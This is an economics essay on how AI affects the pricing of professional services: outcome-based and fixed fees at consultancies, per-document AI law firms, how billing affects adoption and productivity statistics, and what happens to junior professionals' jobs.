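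The theory also leaves out competition between consultants, which might force prices down regardless of what clients can observe. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos treat its match with real contracts as a sign that it is plausible, not as a test of it, and they selected firms that disclose enough about their pricing to analyse. They spoke informally with three Accenture executives while preparing the paper, and their lab has received a gift from Accenture, which had no control over the work.

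### Outcome-based fees at the large consultancies

McKinsey, the best-known example of a move towards outcome-based fees, disclosed in November 2025 that about a quarter of its global fees came from such arrangements. In Business Insider's *AI is reshaping how McKinsey makes money*, the firm's UK managing partner, Michael Birshan, explains that the client names the result it wants and most of the fee depends on whether McKinsey delivers it. If the remaining, fixed part were 30% of the fee, for example, only about 17.5% of McKinsey's total fees would depend on results.

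Kate Smaje, who leads McKinsey's work on technology and AI, says this practice predates AI but suits the large projects in which companies reorganise around AI. Without a comparable figure for the years before generative AI, nobody outside the firm can tell how much of the quarter is new.

Christoph Schweizer, chief executive of Boston Consulting Group (BCG), told The Wall Street Journal in 2026 that three-quarters of the firm's largest AI projects had variable fees, compared with "significantly less than a third" of its other work. Schweizer's first project as a partner also had a variable fee. When an AI project has a target such as lower costs, the client can check whether costs fell, though it may still dispute whether the project was the cause.

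Some figures quoted as evidence of new pricing measure something else. The Miami Herald lists Bain's figure of about 30% alongside McKinsey's 25%, but Bain's figure is the share of its work that involves technology and AI, and the firm could bill all of that work by the day.

Outcome-based fees are much rarer outside the leading firms. 李 (2026) collects several estimates in *方法论没有死，价格死了* ("The method isn't dead, the price is"). According to TSIA, a technology services trade body, such fees bring in an average of 3% of professional services revenue, and the median is zero, meaning that more than half of these organisations earn nothing from them. The billing company Orb studied 80 companies that sell AI agents, where results should be easier to record, and found that only three (3.8%) charged purely by outcome. Nearly all the others combined methods such as subscriptions and usage charges.

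Clients seem willing in principle to change how they pay. HFS Research found in mid-2026 that 76% of corporate buyers were open to paying by outcome or sharing gains, but only 5% had signed such a contract. Channel Dive reports that a survey by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, found 80% of large customers "moving toward" outcome-based models. But AWS mostly surveyed consulting firms that work with it, so the figure largely reflects what sellers think buyers want, and a customer can move toward a model for years without signing a contract.

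Indian software services companies report a similar gap between discussion and contracts. *Indian IT firms see uptick in outcome-based deals driven by AI* (Malik, 2026) reports that these deals are increasing but still bring in a small part of revenue. Tata Consultancy Services is seeing more of them, especially where AI agents run a client's back-office work. Infosys has had more enquiries but no significant increase in deals. Cognizant is the exception, signing 45% of its business process outsourcing contracts this way. Much of that work, such as handling invoices, comes in units that both sides can count. Malik's definition of outcome-based pricing also includes payment for usage, so some of these contracts may set a price per invoice without promising any wider result.

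### Amazon's consulting arm

Clients pressed Amazon for new terms before its consulting arm, AWS Professional Services (ProServe), announced a new way of charging. Internal documents obtained by Business Insider name Booking.com and Danske Bank among the clients that wanted contracts to reflect the time AI saves. According to one passage, clients "shouldn't pay the same rates" if generative AI speeds up a project. The documents also describe a risk to revenue from ProServe's largest customers. ProServe influences more than $10 billion of Amazon's annual revenue, but that figure presumably includes cloud services customers buy after a project, so it is a poor measure of consulting fees.

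Francessca Vasquez, who runs AWS ProServe, says in AWS's *Built from the inside out* that ProServe has replaced charges for time and materials with fixed prices tied to software that is running in the client's business. AI agents now draft requirements, write and test code, and check security, while consultants set priorities and approve important decisions. She says some projects that took months now take days. In June 2026 AWS also announced a new unit that places engineers with customers and, Quartz (2026) reports, organises its work around business results instead of billable hours.

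ProServe's fees are probably less like McKinsey's than the wording "business outcomes" suggests. ProServe's fixed price for working software is easier to put in a contract than a fee based on extra profit, because the two sides have to agree only that the software works, not on what caused the profit. But a fixed price also gives the consultant less reason to care whether anyone uses the software.

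Amazon can also afford to earn less from consulting than an independent firm can. Suppose a project used to cost the client $1 million and AI lets ProServe charge $600,000. If the client starts using the new system six months earlier and spends $100,000 a month on Amazon's cloud, Amazon gains $600,000 in cloud revenue. An independent consultancy making the same price cut would lose $400,000 in fees and have no cloud sales to offset the loss. AWS has not published what share of ProServe's revenue now comes from fixed prices, or how those prices compare with what clients paid before.

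Other companies have stopped charging for time by selling software instead of some consulting. Palantir, which analyses data for governments and companies, used to build a custom system for each client. It now mostly sells access to standard platforms and charges extra for computing. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos say that only some of its contracts link payment to results. PwC has begun to turn some tax and consulting services into AI tools that clients use directly, in some cases for a subscription or usage fee. Fees for access or use let the seller keep the benefit of faster work without having to prove what the work achieved.

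### Law firms that charge per document

New law firms can set prices without protecting existing hourly income. In 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield as the first AI-driven law firm in England and Wales. The firm helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. At launch, it charged £2 for a polite reminder letter and £50 to prepare documents such as a claim form. The client approves each step, and the firm's solicitors remain responsible for the work. The system does not suggest case law, because language models sometimes invent cases.

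Garfield's prices can cover its costs only if people do very little of the work. If a solicitor's time costs the firm £60 an hour, two minutes spent checking a reminder letter would use up the whole £2 fee. The firm planned to have a person check every document at first and later only a sample. The regulator's view of sampling therefore matters more to Garfield's costs than even faster drafting would.

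At these prices, Garfield probably takes little work from established firms. If a solicitor charges £50 for a letter about an unpaid £200 invoice, many small businesses will write off the debt, but they might pay £2 for the letter. Garfield would then be meeting demand that hourly billing had left unmet, as AI also does when it helps people bring their own cases to court.

Crosby, a New York firm that also launched in 2025, competes more directly with ordinary lawyers. It reviews sales contracts, confidentiality agreements and similar documents for fast-growing companies. Its software reviews each document first, its lawyers check the result, and it charges per document. By mid-2025 it had reviewed more than a thousand contracts, a tiny amount of work compared with a large law firm's. Both new firms may have grown considerably since.

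Because Crosby charges per document, it bears the extra cost when a contract takes longer than expected. Suppose, using invented figures, that it charges $300 per contract and a lawyer's time costs it $100 an hour. If nine contracts in ten take half an hour and the tenth takes eight hours, the average cost is $125, but the firm loses $500 on the long one. It could charge more for long contracts or limit how many rounds of negotiation the price includes. When the other side sends back a contract with changes, the client may think the original price covers the next review, while the firm may consider it a new document.

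### Who gained from the new fees

The cases differ most in who asked for the change.

| Case | Who pushed for the change | New fee | Published effect on price |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG International's audit | The client | A lower audit fee | Down 14% |
| AWS ProServe | Clients, then the firm | Fixed price for working software | None |
| McKinsey | The firm, with interest from clients | Mostly dependent on results | None |
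| Garfield and Crosby | The new firms themselves | Price per document or step | No earlier price to compare |

KPMG's case is the only one that includes a price before and after, and the only one in which the client clearly gained. A professional who designs the new fee may keep more of the saving. According to research on software outsourcing cited by Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos, suppliers prefer fixed prices because they know their own costs better than their clients do and can profit from the difference. AI increases that advantage as long as clients can't easily see how much it saves. The advantage may last only until the next renewal, when the client can ask for a discount, as KPMG did.

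Published cases are skewed towards successes and announcements. A consultancy that misses its target and loses half its fee has no reason to publicise it, and the contract is usually confidential. Even the KPMG case became public only because people talked to reporters and a UK company has to file accounts. The cases therefore show that firms can change how they charge, but not how often the new fees fail.

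Evidence suggests many suppliers are not ready for outcome-based fees. TSIA found that 71% of the companies it surveyed were better at describing the value of their work than at delivering it, and more than half couldn't consistently show the value they had promised. Fewer than 10% recorded the client's starting position before a project began, according to 李.

Without that record, the two sides can easily disagree about the fee. Suppose a consultant is due 20% of what an AI system saves a call centre, and annual costs fall from $10 million to $8 million. The consultant asks for $400,000. The client replies that call volume was already falling and costs would have dropped to $9 million anyway, so the fee should be $200,000. They could settle this by first giving the system to a randomly chosen half of the teams, but the client would have to delay the saving in the other half.

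Software priced per result can have a similar problem. Salesforce offers an AI agent for customer support and charges only when the agent resolves a query without human help. A customer who gives up without asking for a person could look much like one who got an answer. A supplier paid this way also has a reason to make it harder to reach a person, so the contract needs a definition of "resolved" that the supplier can't meet simply by ending the conversation.

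Disputes over scope are more likely with a fixed price. If a client asks halfway through a project for the software to handle a second country's tax rules, the supplier has to negotiate, absorb the cost or refuse. AI may make the change quick to program, but someone still has to find out what the rules require and check the result. Earlier research on outsourcing found that time-based contracts suit complex projects better, partly for this reason.

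Thomas Lah, who heads TSIA, suggests three questions to ask before agreeing to an outcome-based fee: whether the supplier knows what the work will cost to deliver, whether both sides can agree in advance what counts as finished, and whether they know what the client spends on the task today. If the answer to any of them is no, the supplier risks a loss or a dispute. The client's purchasing department can also be an obstacle, as law firms have found. In China, 李 reports, buyers still compare consultants by price per day.

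## What pricing means for forecasts of AI adoption, productivity and jobs

A forecast of AI's effect on a profession usually starts with how much of the work AI could do. Pricing matters later, because it affects how much of that work professionals actually do with AI and how much of the saving reaches their clients.

Suppose, as an illustration, that AI could save 15% of a profession's costs if professionals used it for all the suitable work. They use it for 60% of that work, so costs fall by 9%. Clients get a quarter of the saving. The effect on prices is:

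15% × 60% × 25% = 2.25%

A forecaster who used only the first number would predict a price cut more than six times too large. Even 2.25% is slightly too high for a profitable profession, because it is a share of costs, and fees exceed costs. If costs are four-fifths of fees, fees fall by 1.8%.

All three inputs are invented. The 15% lies between the roughly 3% of scheduled time that AI scribes save clinicians and the third or more of drafting time that law students saved. There is hardly any direct evidence for the other two inputs, and they probably depend on each other, since the fee that encourages professionals to use AI also lets them keep the saving. The next example uses the same possible saving to compare a profession on fixed fees with one that bills by the hour at unchanged rates.

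| | Fixed fees | Hourly billing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of suitable work done with AI | 90% | 30% |
| Costs saved | 13.5% | 4.5% |
| Pass-through | 10% | 100% |
| Fall in price, as a share of costs | 1.35% | 4.5% |

The profession that bills by the hour uses a third as much AI as the other, but its clients see a price cut more than three times as large. Whether prices fall or hold steady is therefore a poor guide to how much professionals use AI.

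### How much a few professions can slow the total

If professions with input-based pricing make up 10% of the economy and their AI adoption lags by 20 percentage points, total adoption is 2 points lower than it would be without the lag. For example, if AI is used for 50% of the work elsewhere and 30% in these professions, the total is 48%.

The actual shares are mostly smaller. The table uses 2023 figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Value added by Industry as a Percentage of Gross Domestic Product* (2024), which warns that its most detailed estimates are less reliable than the broad ones.

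| Private industries included | Share of GDP | Effect of a 20-point lag on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 1.3% | 0.3 points |
| Law, accounting and consulting | 3.2% | 0.6 points |
| These three and doctors' offices | 4.7% | 0.9 points |
| These three, all outpatient care and hospitals | 9.1% | 1.8 points |

These shares change slowly. Law's share rose from 1.2% to 1.6% between 1997 and 2008 and fell back to 1.3% after the 2008 recession, according to The FRED Blog. Education, health care and social assistance together made up 8.5% of GDP in 2023 and, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Value Added by Industry* (2026), 8.7% in the second quarter of 2026.

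The last row comes close to the assumed 10% only because it includes hospitals, and Medicare mostly pays hospitals a fixed amount per inpatient stay. Doctors on fee-for-service also keep the benefit when AI shortens a visit. For hourly billing alone, 0.6 points is a high estimate, since auditors and consultants often quote fixed prices.

A sceptic could reasonably define medicine more widely, to cover all medical spending, including things like prescription drugs. That spending was about 17% of GDP in 2023. If payment rules held back AI across all of it, as well as in law, accounting and consulting, the effect would be about 4 points.

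The effect on output is smaller still. If AI cuts the cost of the work it is used for by 15%, a 20-point lag in adoption across a tenth of the economy lowers GDP by about 0.3%. Spread over ten years, that is 0.03 percentage points of growth a year, far too little to notice in the national figures.

This arithmetic assumes that slow adoption in one profession doesn't delay the others. It could cause delays if, for instance, a company can't open a factory until its lawyers finish the contracts. But a client that loses money by waiting has a strong reason to find a faster firm or do the work itself, which limits how long the delay can last.

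The gap in adoption between professions also depends on when the forecaster measures it, because new technologies tend to spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Suppose use of AI takes eight years to rise from 10% to 90% of suitable work along an S-shaped (logistic) curve, and one profession follows the same curve a year and a half behind. That profession trails by about 5 percentage points when the others reach 10%, 20 points when they reach 50%, and 10 points when they reach 90%. A gap that widens from 5 points to 20 could therefore reflect a constant delay, and a forecaster who extended the trend would badly overestimate the future gap.

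### A price index built on hours and rates

Official statistics may not show the productivity gain from AI, even where professionals use it heavily. Statisticians measure an industry's real output by dividing its revenue by a price index. If the index doesn't reflect a fall in price, they record too little output.

Consulting shows how this can happen with hourly work. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *New Producer Price Indexes for Management Consulting Services*, a description from 2007, the agency prices most consulting as follows:

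1. It selects actual contracts from each firm and notes how many hours each type of consultant worked on them.
2. The firm regularly reports its current hourly rates and the realisation rate it would expect on the same contract.
3. The agency multiplies the original hours by the new rates, then adjusts for the realisation rate.
4. If the firm reports that the job now takes fewer hours, the agency updates the hours and counts the difference as a change in price.

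The fourth step would capture all of AI's savings if firms reported them. But estimating how long an old contract would take with today's tools is harder than looking up current rates, and a consultancy that doesn't want its clients to know how much time it saves may not have made that estimate.

The earlier legal matter shows what happens if nobody updates the hours. AI cuts the work from 20 hours to 12, and the client gets the same result.

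| How the firm charges | Bill | Price index | Measured output | Measured output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly, still $400 | $4,800 | 100 | −40% | No change |
| Hourly, raised to $667 | $8,000 | 167 | −40% | No change |
| Fixed fee | $8,000 | 100 | No change | +67% |
| Hourly, still $400, hours updated | $4,800 | 60 | No change | +67% |

In the first two rows the entire gain disappears because the index prices 20 hours of a lawyer's time, so a matter that took 12 hours counts as three-fifths of a matter. The firm with a fixed fee does the same work but appears 67% more productive. If lawyers moved to fixed fees, their measured productivity could start to grow faster simply because the statistics had begun to capture the savings.

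The official price index for legal services seems to mainly follow hourly rates, which most firms raise once a year. It rose 5.2% between December 2025 and January 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index by Commodity* (2026). A nearly identical bureau series rose only about 2% over the following nine months. This timing doesn't prove that the index misses changes in hours, since firms could also report those changes once a year.

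Legal prices rose by about 7.9% over the year to June 2026, while producer prices in general rose by 5.5%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Indexes* (2026). The legal increase is close to the 7.3% rise in law firms' rates that Thomson Reuters found for 2025. Legal work may be getting more expensive, and AI may have done nothing to lower its cost, but the index would look much the same if AI had cut the hours per matter and firms hadn't reported it.

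Official statistics may have missed productivity gains in legal services even before AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index by Industry* (2026) shows legal prices more than tripling between 1996 and 2025. The real output of legal services was almost the same in 2017 as in 1998, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Chain-Type Quantity Index for Real GDP* (2025), although lawyers moved much of their research online and began to use software to sort evidence over that period. The flat output is a reason to suspect that the statistics missed a productivity gain, but it isn't proof, because demand also fell sharply after the 2008 financial crisis.

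For GDP as a whole, much of this error cancels out. When a manufacturer hires a law firm, statisticians who undercount the firm's output also undercount the manufacturer's legal input, so they credit the manufacturer with value that the lawyers added. The error remains mainly where households buy the service, and individuals provided only 24% of legal revenue in the 2012 Economic Census. If AI saved 15% of legal hours and the index missed all of it, measured GDP would be too low by roughly 0.05%, although law itself would look stagnant.

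### Counting visits or counting patients

In medicine, official statistics mostly track the price and quantity of services such as doctor visits and hospital stays, so more services count as more output. A tool that makes a visit unnecessary therefore reduces measured output, even if the patient is just as healthy.

Suppose a patient with high blood pressure has four $100 visits a year. An AI service that costs $60 a year adjusts the patient's medicine and replaces two of the visits, so annual spending falls from $400 to $260. A statistician who counts services would record two fewer visits at the same price, partly offset by the new software, while one who counts patients treated would record the same output at a 35% lower price.

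The Bureau of Labor Statistics has built experimental indexes that price the treatment of a disease, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes spending and prices for about 260 conditions. Both approaches handle the blood pressure example better than the standard accounts do. If an AI scribe's fuller note moves a visit from level 3 to level 4, an index based on services can count the visit as a larger service, so the higher billing appears as productivity growth. An index based on conditions would instead show that treating the patient had become more expensive.

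Neither approach measures whether patients get better. *Productivity Growth in the U.S. Medical Care Sector* (Ackley, Dunn and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the condition-based figures for gains in life expectancy, counting only the gains estimated to come from medicine. Official productivity in health care and social assistance grew by 0.16% a year from 2000 to 2019, compared with about 1.7% a year after the adjustment.

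The official figures are therefore too low by about 1.5 percentage points a year, but the gap could plausibly be anywhere from zero to more than five points. The estimate depends heavily on the value placed on a healthy year of life and on how much of the improvement in health is due to medical care. Ackley and colleagues also measure something closer to patients' welfare than to output as the national accounts usually define it.

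If a 1.5-point error in a sector that makes up 17% of the economy carried over directly to GDP, GDP figures would understate growth by about a quarter of a point a year, roughly eight times the 0.03 points from the adoption lag in the earlier illustration. Forecasters who want to know what AI does for medicine will probably learn more from better measures of output than from better estimates of how payment rules slow adoption.

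### Forecasts that expect slow institutions

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for slow diffusion. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products, and both from the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades too.

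Hourly billing fits this argument well, because buying software doesn't change it. So does Medicare's slow process for pricing new codes.

But people who expected AI to move fast have recently been more accurate. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (October 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most forecasters had guessed too low. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, were among the furthest off. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

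Revenue is a better test of the slow-diffusion argument than benchmark scores because it depends on customers deciding to pay, but it doesn't show who those customers are. The software company described earlier was spending $856 a month per developer on one AI tool by April 2026. If employers spent that much on each of five million programmers worldwide, AI companies would earn about $51 billion a year, half of Todd's total. AI companies could therefore beat revenue forecasts even if lawyers still drafted most of their contracts without AI.

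Forecasters have tended to overestimate how quickly billing will change. The use of alternative legal fees, for example, has grown far more slowly than people in the industry predicted. If AI keeps improving faster than forecasters expect while payment rules change more slowly than they expect, the conflict between the two will grow before it eases. Annual rate increases can make up for the revenue lost to small savings in hours, but not to large ones.

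Forecasters should therefore be wary of expecting slow progress in general because of hourly billing. It is safer to start from the observed growth in AI use and adjust for pricing only in tasks where saving time reduces somebody's income. That means lowering the forecast for research and drafting billed by the hour, but not for medical notes.

### Adoption by sector

The Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of American businesses whether they use AI. About a quarter do, according to figures in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%.

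The gap between those firms and the average is more than 35 points, much larger than the 20-point lag assumed above. Pricing can explain little of it, because most businesses that don't use AI are not professional practices. Restaurants, builders and shops don't lose fees when they save time, but they have less work that a language model can do.

Lawyers don't appear to be behind on this measure. In Clio's survey, more than 70% of solo lawyers and small firms used AI. That figure is probably too high for a fair comparison, but the error would have to be very large for lawyers to be below the national average. If hourly billing causes a lag, we should look for it in the share of billable work that lawyers do with AI.

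The Census survey can't measure that, because it counts firms rather than hours. Broad sectors also combine businesses that charge in different ways. The standard classification puts law, accounting and consulting in professional, scientific and technical services, where they produce only about 40% of the value added. That sector also includes software services, engineering and scientific research, so rapid adoption by programmers could hide slow adoption by lawyers.

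### Payment rules in economic forecasts

Forecasts of AI's effect on the whole economy generally leave out payment rules. A good example is *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by Daron Acemoglu, who also co-wrote the study of Medicare's switch to fixed hospital payments. It estimates how much AI will raise total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour and capital used, over ten years. The main calculation is roughly:

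20% of tasks exposed to AI × 23% of those profitable to automate × 14.4% cost saving = 0.66%

The second number, 23%, doesn't account for payment rules, though it could. It comes from research on computer vision that compared the cost of a system with the wages it would save. That comparison suits an employer who keeps the saving. A law firm that bills by the hour would also have to subtract the fees it loses, so it would find fewer tasks worth automating.

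Allowing for less automation in law, accounting and consulting would hardly change Acemoglu's estimate. If these professions automated only half as many tasks as he assumes, and their tasks were as exposed as everyone else's, the estimate would fall from 0.66% to 0.65%, a relative fall of 1.6%. These professions are probably more exposed than average, but even tripling the correction would leave the estimate at about 0.63%. It is much more sensitive to the share of tasks exposed and the saving on each, and his figures for both may look low now that AI agents can do long pieces of work.

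Narayanan and Kapoor discuss institutions in general without estimating the effect of a particular fee. Fooken and colleagues model payment, but they don't predict when AI will become capable enough for doctors to turn against it. Zhang and colleagues model competition between law firms but leave out hourly billing. PwC's projection of employers' medical costs for 2027 comes closest to a dated forecast that includes payment. It allows for higher bills from AI documentation, but it forecasts spending and gives little indication of how much AI clinics will use.

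### What happens to the people whose time AI saves

A firm can use saved time to do more work, keep the gain as profit, or employ fewer people. Suppose a firm pays ten professionals $100,000 each a year and earns $2 million a year in fees. AI then saves a fifth of their hours, equal to the work of two people. The table shows the firm's yearly surplus before deducting overheads and the cost of AI. The surplus was $1 million before the firm used AI.

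| Fee | Keeps all ten, no new work | Cuts two jobs | Keeps all ten, fills the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly, same rate | $600,000 | $800,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Fixed | $1,000,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,500,000 |

Cutting two jobs adds $200,000 to the firm's surplus under either fee. Filling the staff's free time with new work adds at least twice that, so both firms would rather find work than dismiss people. Although the fee doesn't directly change the gain from cutting jobs, partners who have just lost 40% of their surplus are probably quicker to cut them than partners who have lost nothing.

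Hourly billing protects jobs in two other ways. First, it may discourage the firm from using AI, so fewer hours are saved. Second, if the firm uses AI and keeps its hourly rate unchanged, each matter becomes 20% cheaper. If clients then spend the same total as before, they buy 25% more matters, which takes exactly the ten people's time. A firm that keeps its fixed price gives clients no reason to buy more. Forecasts of job losses therefore need an estimate of how much of the saving firms pass on to clients, which most of them lack.

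A clinic on fee-for-service will use a doctor's saved time for more visits as long as patients are waiting. A clinic on capitation earns nothing from extra visits, so it gains by having each doctor look after more patients. If ten doctors care for 20,000 patients and AI saves a fifth of their time, eight could care for the same patients. The clinic then either enrols another 5,000 patients or doesn't replace the next two doctors who leave. A public hospital with salaried staff and a long waiting list will probably treat more people, because its budget already covers staff pay.

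Support staff whose time nobody bills for are at risk of losing work to AI under every payment method, because their employer keeps all the money it saves by replacing them. When the University of Wisconsin introduced an AI scribe, its remote human scribes lost most of their work, while the clinicians kept their jobs. Nobody in the health system had a reason to protect the scribes' work under fee-for-service payment.

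### Why junior staff are exposed

Law, accounting and consulting firms charge clients more for junior staff than the staff cost them, and much of the partners' profit comes from the difference. Suppose a junior lawyer costs a firm $250,000 a year and bills 1,600 hours at $300, or $480,000. The firm makes $230,000 from that lawyer. It breaks even at about 833 hours, so AI can remove nearly half of the lawyer's billable work before the firm loses money on them.

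The markup on juniors' hours protects juniors for a while under hourly billing, because a partner who gives their work to AI loses the profit on it. They could lose that protection if clients refuse to pay for hours that software could have saved. Under a fixed fee, the bill doesn't depend on juniors' hours, so the partner gains straight away by replacing them with AI. Juniors can therefore lose work under either type of fee, but probably later and more suddenly under hourly billing.

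Partners are less exposed than juniors because clients pay them for judgement, relationships and taking responsibility. AI also makes partners more productive, whereas much of a junior's job is producing the first drafts that AI now writes.

Something similar happened after the financial crisis, without generative AI. Many corporate clients stopped paying for inexperienced lawyers, and first-year associates' share of billed hours fell from 3.4% in 2009 to 1.2% in 2014, according to billing data from the research firm CEB. Firms gave some of the simpler work to temporary lawyers and outside suppliers. The number of American legal employees below management level fell from about 910,000 before the crisis to 865,000 a few years later, and had recovered only to about 875,000 by 2018.

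Firms also have a reason to keep hiring juniors, because they will need some of them to become partners. Hourly billing used to pass most of the cost of training juniors on to clients. If clients stop paying for it, each firm has to fund training as an investment, and may hope to hire people whom a competitor has trained instead. Junior hiring could then fall further than AI's abilities alone would justify.

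### Pay, hours and young workers

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in Denmark to official records of their earnings and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations that seemed especially exposed to AI chatbots, including accounting, law and programming. Chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and the study ruled out average effects larger than about 1%.

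In Humlum and Vestergaard's surveys from 2023 and 2024, workers reported that chatbots saved them about 3% of their time on average, so there was little gain to share. Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that only 3% to 7% of the productivity gain reached workers as higher pay. Chatbots then answered questions but couldn't carry out a day's work on their own, so this is weak evidence about the tools of 2026.

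Employment data like Denmark's also don't show billable hours. An associate on a full-time contract who bills 1,500 hours instead of 1,900 still appears as working full time. A firm that bills by the hour could therefore lose a good deal of revenue before the data showed any change.

Younger workers in the United States seem to have done worse. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, uses payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for millions of Americans. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, after adjusting for changes that affected everyone at the same firm. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them, and employers hired fewer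 people rather than cutting pay.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. An average across workers of all ages can stay flat while the youngest group shrinks, and people who were never hired don't appear in a survey of workers. The studies also cover different countries, and the American one includes occupations where employers may have cut back for other reasons.

The main dispute is about those other reasons. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped, interest rates rose in 2022, and a change in American tax law made it more expensive to employ software developers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the pattern remains when they leave out technology companies and computing jobs, which answers part of the objection. Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found no sign in 2025 that AI was disrupting the mix of occupations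 across the whole workforce, but a fall limited to workers in their early twenties could easily be too small to show up in a measure that broad.

Neither study separates employers by how they charge. Programmers and customer service staff, two of the clearest cases in the payroll data, mostly work for companies that sell products and keep whatever they save on wages. If hourly billing protects junior jobs, junior lawyers should have fared better than junior programmers with similar exposure to AI.

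### Hiring in law, accounting and radiology

So far junior lawyers have fared well, with headcount at American law firms and associates' hours both rising. But strong demand for legal work would have protected their jobs however firms charged. Large firms also recruit many associates while they are still students, so a decision to hire fewer because of AI would take a couple of years to reduce headcount.

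Accounting jobs show more signs of decline than legal jobs. The résumé study of American audit firms linked investment in AI to fewer accountants, especially junior ones. In August 2025 Business Insider reported that, according to an internal presentation, PwC planned to cut US entry-level hiring by about a third over three years. PwC cited AI but also unusually low staff turnover, which reduces the need for recruits. Auditors often charge a fixed price, so replacing junior staff's hours with AI benefits them more directly than it benefits lawyers who bill by the hour. The difference between the two professions fits the incentive model, but one firm's plans and a study that ends in 2019 are weak evidence for it.

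Radiologists have done best of the three, although Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology positions in 2025, 4% more than in 2024, according to Deena Mousa's article *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) in the magazine Works in Progress. Radiologists earned an average of $520,000, 48% more than in 2015.

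Mousa gives several reasons why radiologists are still in demand despite AI. Software often performs worse in a new hospital than in tests, regulators and insurers are reluctant to let it work alone, and radiologists spend much of their time on things other than reading scans. Faster reading may also have led doctors to order more scans. Payment per reading could contribute, because it favours AI that assists radiologists over AI that replaces their readings. But radiologists would be in demand under any payment method as long as the number of scans grows faster than the number of people who can read them.

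Rising demand also makes the wider medical figures hard to interpret. Outpatient health care in the United States had 9.5 million jobs in 2025, 2.9% more than in 2024 and 15% more than in 2021, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Health Care and Social Assistance* (2026). AI scribes spread through American clinics over the same period. But an ageing population needed more care in any case, and the little time scribes save could not have offset much of that growth.
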